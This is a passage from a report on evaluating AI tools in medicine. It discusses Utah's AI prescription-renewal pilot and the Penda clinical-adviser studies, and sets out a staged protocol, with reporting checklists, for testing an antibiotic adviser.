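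Supporters also say that critics compare the software with an ideal doctor. Doctronic notes in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. This is a fair point, and a system that asks every patient about side effects may be more thorough than a busy clinic. But none of the pilots has a comparison group of patients who renewed in the usual way, so they can't show whether the software is safer.

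### The case against

The medical board's main objection is that the software lacks context. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, likewise argues that a renewal may depend on whether a patient's condition has changed or a laboratory test is overdue. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) says, for example, that the software, unlike a pharmacist, can't measure the blood pressure of someone who asks for more lisinopril.

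The state replies that the software asks about these matters and refers doubtful cases, as it did with 28% of requests. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), officials weighed the advantages of requiring access to the patient's existing health record against how little information clinicians often have when they renew a drug. Later slides list better access to records among the pilot's improvements. Records would help with overdue tests and past diagnoses, but not with a blood pressure that nobody has measured. For lisinopril, the system could require a recent reading from a pharmacy or a home monitor before it renews the prescription.

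Critics also ask who is accountable. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that "medicine isn't just about arriving at an answer" but also about judgement, context and accountability. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford thinks the contract is unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if a prescribing error injures someone.

The state answers that a licensed physician is the prescriber of record for every prescription, that companies must self-insure or buy malpractice cover, and that patients keep their right to sue. This protects patients' claims for compensation better than critics sometimes suggest. The office also says in its published answers that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are unchanged. But in the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against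 physicians whose only role is to be the named prescriber. It would be unfair to discipline a physician for a prescription she never saw, but the exemption makes her name on it weak evidence that anyone took professional responsibility for it.

Another worry is that review will shrink as people get used to the system. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the medical board to press for safeguards that preserve physician oversight. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Aaron and Robertson (2026), in *The First AI Drug Prescriber*, note that the planned list already includes corticosteroids, antidepressants and anticlotting drugs. Doctronic's founders have told Fierce Healthcare that they hope to add more medicines and can "tune the system" to approve more requests.

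As a safeguard, the state must approve each move to a new phase and can end a pilot at any time. It showed that it is willing to slow the process down when it required 250 prescriptions per group. But if Doctronic tunes its software to refer fewer patients, the agreement rates from the first phase will have come from an older, more cautious version. The state could require the company to repeat prior review after any change that makes the software approve more requests, starting with the drugs for which a wrong renewal would do the most harm.

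## Writing the study protocol

In a protocol, researchers set out before a study begins whom they will study, what they will compare and which result would count as success. If they publish it, readers can check whether they kept to it. In the summary of *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), posted the month before the Penda trial began, PATH promised to examine decisions to refer patients for more advanced care. In their article on the results, Agweyu and colleagues count delayed or missed referrals within the combined primary outcome, but do not list referral for advanced care as a separate outcome. Researchers can also publish protocols for observational studies, as Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) did in *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* for a study with community health workers in Rwanda.

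Suppose a network of clinics wants to test the antibiotic adviser specified earlier. The tool reads an officer's findings on a patient with fever, cough or a sore throat and recommends giving or withholding an antibiotic. The officer then writes the order. The sample sizes and thresholds in this example are invented.

### Silent running

In silent running, the software processes live records but clinicians never see its output. This shows whether the software can handle real notes, which contain abbreviations, gaps and local drug names.

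A panel of physicians reviews a random sample of 1,500 of the adviser's recommendations. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, the Penda safety study, started from a sample of the same size. A sample of 1,500 is large enough to estimate a 2% rate to within one percentage point, even if clustering halves the effective sample size.

Penda gave clinicians the tool in February 2024, after some local testing, but did not advertise for physicians to review the records until almost a year later. One mistake these physicians found was that the tool treated an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although this can be normal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. An antibiotic adviser with the same fault might suspect pneumonia in healthy children. Running the adviser silently at first could reveal the fault before any clinician read its advice.

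The software must receive only what the officer knew when the advice would have appeared. McKinney and colleagues warn against test records that include later steps, such as a record that already shows antibiotics when the model is being tested on detecting sepsis.

The panel should rate the tool's recommendation and the officer's actual plan on the same scale, without knowing which is which. In the Penda safety study, reviewers found major safety concerns in 2.5% of the tool's responses (95% interval 1.8 to 3.5) and severe or life-threatening risks in 9% of the officers' first notes. A fixed limit of 2% would have stopped that tool, even though the officers' own plans may have been more dangerous. The two figures can't show which was more dangerous because they come from different rating questions. The tool under test must therefore give dangerous advice no more often than the officers'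 plans are dangerous, and in no more than 1% of records.

Sometimes the silent tool will detect a pneumonia that the officer missed. The protocol should require a physician to review every case in which the tool advised treatment and the officer gave none, on the same day, and to phone the patient if necessary. This takes staff time and slightly changes the care under study, but it would be hard to defend collecting such warnings and reading them only months later.

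### Simulated cases and a supervised start

The next study tests whether officers decide better with the advice. Eighty officers each work through 12 cases, some without advice, some with correct advice and some with advice containing planted errors. The main outcome is the share of correct decisions about antibiotics.

Researchers can combine this result with the error rate from silent running. If correct advice adds 8 percentage points, wrong advice subtracts 30, and 10% of the tool's advice is wrong, the expected gain is 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 30, or 4.2 points. They proceed with the adviser only if the whole confidence interval for the expected gain is above zero.

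The cases should be in the language officers use for their notes. Mwaniki and colleagues cite a Rwandan study in which models scored 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on a five-point scale when the cases were in Kinyarwanda, though they still outscored local clinicians.

In the supervised start, ten officers use the adviser with 400 patients, and a physician examines each patient before treatment begins, as in the Nigerian study by Abaluck and colleagues. Researchers compare the officer's first impression, her final plan and the physician's plan. The main outcome is how often the advice turns an acceptable plan into a dangerous one. If even one such case could have killed or disabled a patient, the researchers pause the study until they have found and fixed the cause.

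Four hundred patients are enough to reveal practical faults, such as advice that appears after the patient has left the room, but too few to rule out rare harm. Developers may correct the tool during this stage, but any change to the model or its instructions restarts the patient count.

### The randomised trial and routine use

The trial tests whether the adviser reduces antibiotic use without leaving more patients ill. It needs two primary outcomes, the share of patients who receive an antibiotic and the rate of treatment failure within 14 days. The adviser has to succeed on both, because a tool that discouraged all antibiotics would do well on the first. Researchers test the second for non-inferiority, meaning that they check whether it is worse by no more than a margin they chose beforehand.

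The trial needs about 10,000 patients if the margin is one percentage point, the failure rate is 2%, and clustering and losses are as the Penda investigators assumed. Halving the margin would raise that number to about 40,000. A one-point margin would tolerate a rise in failures from 2% to almost 3%, which is nearly half as many again. Most of the extra failures would be return visits for lingering symptoms, but some could be untreated pneumonia, so patients and clinicians should help to choose the margin.

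If the adviser passes, the clinics adopt it and check antibiotic use, reported harms and a random sample of records every month. If every clinic has the adviser, a change in prescribing is hard to interpret, because an influenza outbreak could also cause one. The network could switch the adviser off in a few clinics for randomly chosen weeks. This would keep a comparison group and show whether officers still manage without it.

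The Penda safety study recommends continuous monitoring, as is done for new drugs, but questions why developers and clinics would accept the extra work if no regulator requires it. A clinic network can make monitoring a condition of purchase.

Five stages may take two years, and the model will be old by then. Silent running and simulated cases can overlap, because neither exposes patients to the model's advice. Skipping them would save a few months but would expose patients to faults that reviewers could have found first.

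### Choices to settle before the trial

The typical user is anyone who would have the tool if the clinics adopted it, including an officer who dislikes computers and one who works only nights. In July 2024, officers used Penda's tool in 29% of consultations at one clinic and 54% at another. By September, one clinic had reached 81%. A trial run only in the clinics that use the tool most would overestimate how much officers elsewhere would use it. Researchers should invite every eligible officer and report how many decline.

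In the Penda trial, officers providing usual care without the tool could use their routine information resources. Agweyu and colleagues do not specify whether these included chatbots on the officers' own phones. If the adviser lowers prescribing by 10 percentage points compared with no AI, and officers use a chatbot with the same effect in 30% of control visits, the trial will show a difference of only 7 points. This is the right figure for a network deciding whether to buy the adviser, but it understates the effect of AI advice on prescribing.

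Researchers should allow whatever chatbot use the clinics normally allow and measure it in both arms. They couldn't enforce a ban on chatbot use on personal phones, and a ban would make the control arm unlike ordinary care. After a few randomly chosen shifts, each officer could answer one confidential question about whether she had asked a chatbot about a patient that day. If many say yes, researchers could add a third arm with an approved general chatbot to test whether the specialised adviser adds anything.

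**Training.** Officers should get only as much training as the network could give everyone later. For the adviser, that might be an hour on how to use it and the mistakes it makes. If the session also covers when to prescribe antibiotics, the control arm needs that part too, because otherwise the effect of the lesson will be mistaken for an effect of the adviser.

**Reliance and overrides.** Reviewers in the Penda safety study attributed an officer's change to the tool if it matched the tool's output and differed from the officer's first notes. But the officer may have already planned the change but not yet typed it. The adviser's two-tap first impression reduces this problem. Penda's officers consulted the tool more than once in some visits, producing 1,880 responses in 1,469 visits, and the reviewers assessed only the first response in each visit. The adviser's protocol uses the last recommendation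 shown before the officer signs. An override is an order that contradicts that recommendation on whether to give an antibiotic, while a different drug or dose counts as adapting the advice.

Penda chose 30 physicians from 162 applicants to review cases, gave them a half-day workshop and had them score 30 practice records. To pass, they could differ from the agreed answer by one step on up to half of the scores, but never by more. All 30 passed, so the exercise screened nobody out, though it may have made them more consistent. A second physician checked only 10% of the cases. In the adviser study, a second reviewer should see every recommendation that the first calls dangerous and an equal number that the first calls safe.

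### When the model changes

A product name is not enough to identify a model. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* points out that a chatbot can keep its name while the model behind it changes. Obong’o and colleagues report that the early version of Penda's tool used GPT4, while the Penda safety study reports that it used GPT-4o. Obong’o and colleagues do report that Penda added one of the tool's four prompts in September, during the study, and changed nothing else.

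Agweyu and colleagues are more precise: they give the model's settings, including a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply, and they published the full instructions. But they identify the model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, although the first patients enrolled earlier, on 22 April. They may have meant May 2024, when OpenAI first released GPT-4o, or the model may have changed early in the trial. Researchers could check which model was used if the software stored the exact model identifier with every reply.

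The researchers freeze the adviser's model, instructions and settings, the guideline passages it can search, and the code that selects which notes to send. McKinney and colleagues also recommend sending each case as a separate request, so that earlier patients can't influence the answer. The contract should require the vendor to keep the frozen version running until the last patient's visit. If a security fault forces a change, the researchers pause the trial, test the replacement, record the date of the change, and report results overall and for the periods before and after it.

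Investigators test a replacement model on a fixed set of cases with agreed answers, which they keep private so the cases stay out of training data. Suppose the old version gets 270 of 300 cases right and the new one gets 276, correcting 14 of the old version's errors but making eight new ones. McNemar's test, which compares two sets of answers to the same cases, uses only these 22 cases. If both versions were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8 would occur about 29% of the time, so the improvement may be chance. The eight new errors matter more than the total, and if five of them are missed pneumonias, the new version shouldn't replace the old one.

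Researchers should also run the old version several times. If eight of its answers change between runs, eight changes after an update are within the normal variation.

The case for relying on an old trial after an update runs as follows:

1. The old version helped officers in the trial.
2. The new version's advice is at least as good on the fixed test set.
3. Officers will use the new advice as well as they used the old.
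4. So the new version will help at least as much.

The test set supports the second premise, provided it resembles the clinics' current patients, but it provides no evidence for the third. A new model may write more persuasively, or make rarer mistakes that officers have stopped looking for. The test set is enough to check a corrected drug name in the instructions. A new model should also go through silent running and a small simulated-case study with planted errors. If the update lets the tool fill in orders, the network needs a new trial, because that changes the officer's part in the decision.

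Another option is to update the model during the trial whenever a new version passes these tests. The trial then evaluates the tool together with its rules for updating, which is closer to how clinics will use it. However, when results are averaged across versions, good results from one can hide bad results from another.

### Patients and clinicians as research subjects

For the Penda safety study, an ethics committee waived patient consent because the records contained no names and the study posed minimal risk. The researchers replaced the records of patients who had opted out of research. Silent running could follow the same rules, but clinics should tell patients if their notes go to an outside company. Officers sometimes type names into free text, so removing the name field may not remove every name.

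In the randomised trial, Agweyu and colleagues obtained written consent from patients before the consultation. Patients aged 12 to 18 had to agree themselves, and a guardian also had to consent. Only 322 of 10,913 eligible patients declined, so asking everyone was practical.

The officers are subjects too, because the study records their mistakes. An officer may not feel free to refuse an invitation from her manager, so an outside researcher should recruit the officers and keep managers from learning who declined. Officers in the control arm also work without the tool, so working without it doesn't by itself reveal that an officer declined. The research assistants who enrol patients do need to know which officers consented, so that they don't enrol patients of those who haven't, which was a problem in the Penda trial.

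The employer should agree in writing not to use individual study data for pay, promotion or discipline. An outside team should hold the key that links names to decisions. The protocol must include an exception for an officer who is putting patients in immediate danger, and the consent form should describe it. Some officers may refuse to take part because of this exception, but the researchers could not keep a promise of complete secrecy.

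Researchers should tell officers about the planted errors on the same day, before the officers see another patient. Using several sets of cases, each with different errors, will limit the damage if officers warn their colleagues.

### The safety board and the vendor

An independent safety board sees the results while a trial is running and can recommend stopping it. In the Penda trial, investigators had to report deaths and other serious events to the board within 48 hours. The board held an early review after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial.

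With a thousand patients, at the rates in that trial, each arm would have had about ten treatment failures and two deaths or admissions, too few to provide much statistical evidence. The adviser's board should therefore read individual cases, especially those in which the tool advised against an antibiotic and the patient later needed hospital care. The board should include a clinician who knows local practice, a statistician and someone who understands how such software fails. None of them should work for the network or the vendor.

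Vendors often supply the tool, technical help or money. The quality-improvement study by Korom and colleagues tested an OpenAI model, and seven of its 18 authors worked at OpenAI. Agweyu and colleagues had funding from the Gates Foundation for the randomised trial, and OpenAI's model was chosen before the company offered support.

The clinic network can also have a conflict of interest. Robert Korom and Sarah Kiptinness, who work at Penda and hold stock options in it, were among the trial's investigators. They were also two of the four physicians who agreed on the answers used to train reviewers in the Penda safety study. Penda's own quality team then checked whether harmful advice had injured anyone, and found no injuries. An outside clinician should repeat that check, although Penda's staff know the records best and none of this shows that the findings are wrong.

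The adviser's vendor may explain how the software works and repair it. The vendor should not see results by arm during the trial, choose the outcomes, analyse the data or be able to block publication.

### What the reporting guidelines ask for

A reporting guideline is a checklist of what a protocol or article should describe, so a study can satisfy every item and still have a poor design.

| Guideline | When it applies | Use for the antibiotic adviser |
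|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM | Developing or evaluating a language model | Silent running, and details of the model at every stage |
| DECIDE-AI | Early, small-scale use in live care | Supervised start |
| SPIRIT 2025 with SPIRIT-AI | Protocol of a randomised trial | Before the trial |
| CONSORT 2025 with CONSORT-AI | Report of a randomised trial | After the trial |
| CHART | Testing a chatbot that summarises evidence or gives health advice | Separate tests of the chatbots officers already use |

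Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, ask for the model's version, the prompts, the qualifications of the people who judge its output and the intended level of human oversight. Their checklist applies the item on temperature and other model settings to several kinds of study, but not to evaluations in healthcare. The item may still apply if a study also belongs to another category, and researchers in clinics should report the settings even if it doesn't.

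The DECIDE-AI checklist has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. It covers how researchers recruited and trained users, who made the final decision, changes to the system, and why users departed from its advice. In *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025) found that 19 studies met 85% of the general items but only 30% of those specific to AI. Nine of the studies came out before the checklist, which partly explains the low figure.

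*Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) adds 15 items to SPIRIT, the general checklist for trial protocols. Researchers must state the tool's version, how they will handle missing or poor input, what skill users need and how the output feeds into decisions. They must also plan an analysis of the tool's errors or justify not having one. CONSORT-AI adds 11 items for the final report, according to *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions* explains that the final report must state whether the version changed during the trial.

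The AI extensions to SPIRIT and CONSORT both date from 2020, before the current language models. The general checklists changed in 2025. *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* describes a new section on open science and more attention to harms and comparison treatments. ECRIN's *CONSORT 2025 statement* lists new items on conflicts of interest and on which sites and clinicians were eligible. Researchers should use the 2025 checklists and add the AI items from 2020.

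Researchers who use CHART report the chatbot's exact identity, how they developed and entered their questions, the stored replies and any potentially harmful answers. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research* (2026) describes a newer option, REFINE, a 44-item checklist for medical studies of language models and other large general-purpose models.

These checklists barely cover whether clinicians rely on advice appropriately. DECIDE-AI comes closest, because it covers how often users agreed with the system and whether they changed their minds. But it has no item for separating agreement with right advice from agreement with wrong advice. Studies often omit even the overall rate of agreement. Only two of the six studies in *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* assessed agreement.

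Reporting guidelines give even less attention to who makes the decision. TRIPOD-LLM includes the intended level of oversight, which may differ from the actual level when 200 drafts are waiting. None of TRIPOD-LLM, SPIRIT-AI and DECIDE-AI specifically covers how long clinicians had to check the advice, or whether overriding it had consequences for them. The adviser's protocol should add both, along with the officer's first impression and separate counts of justified and unjustified overrides.

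### The protocol on one page

| | Silent running | Simulated cases | Supervised start | Randomised trial | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the advice safe on real notes? | Do officers decide better and catch errors? | Does it work safely in a clinic? | Does it cut antibiotic use without more treatment failures? | Does it stay safe and useful? |
| Participants | 1,500 records | 80 officers, 12 cases each | 10 officers, 400 patients | About 110 officers, 10,000 patients | All users |
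| Comparison | Officers' actual plans | No advice, right advice, planted errors | First impression, final plan, physician's plan | Usual care, including officers' own chatbots | Clinics with the tool off in random weeks |
| Main outcome | Dangerous recommendations | Correct antibiotic decisions | Acceptable plans made dangerous | Antibiotics given; treatment failure by day 14 | Antibiotics given; harms; errors in sampled records |
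| Continue if | No more danger than officers' plans, and at most 1% | Expected gain is clearly above zero | No unresolved dangerous fault | Fewer antibiotics, and failures rise by less than 1 point | Results stay close to the trial's |
| Stop or pause if | Either limit is exceeded | Expected gain could be zero or less | One plan made dangerous enough to kill or disable | The safety board finds probable serious harm | Harm rises, or an update fails its tests |
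| Consent | Waiver, with opt-out | Officers | Officers and patients | Officers and patients | Notice to patients; agreed limits on staff data |
| Model | Frozen | Same version, with planted errors | Changes allowed, but the count restarts | Frozen | Updates only after testing |
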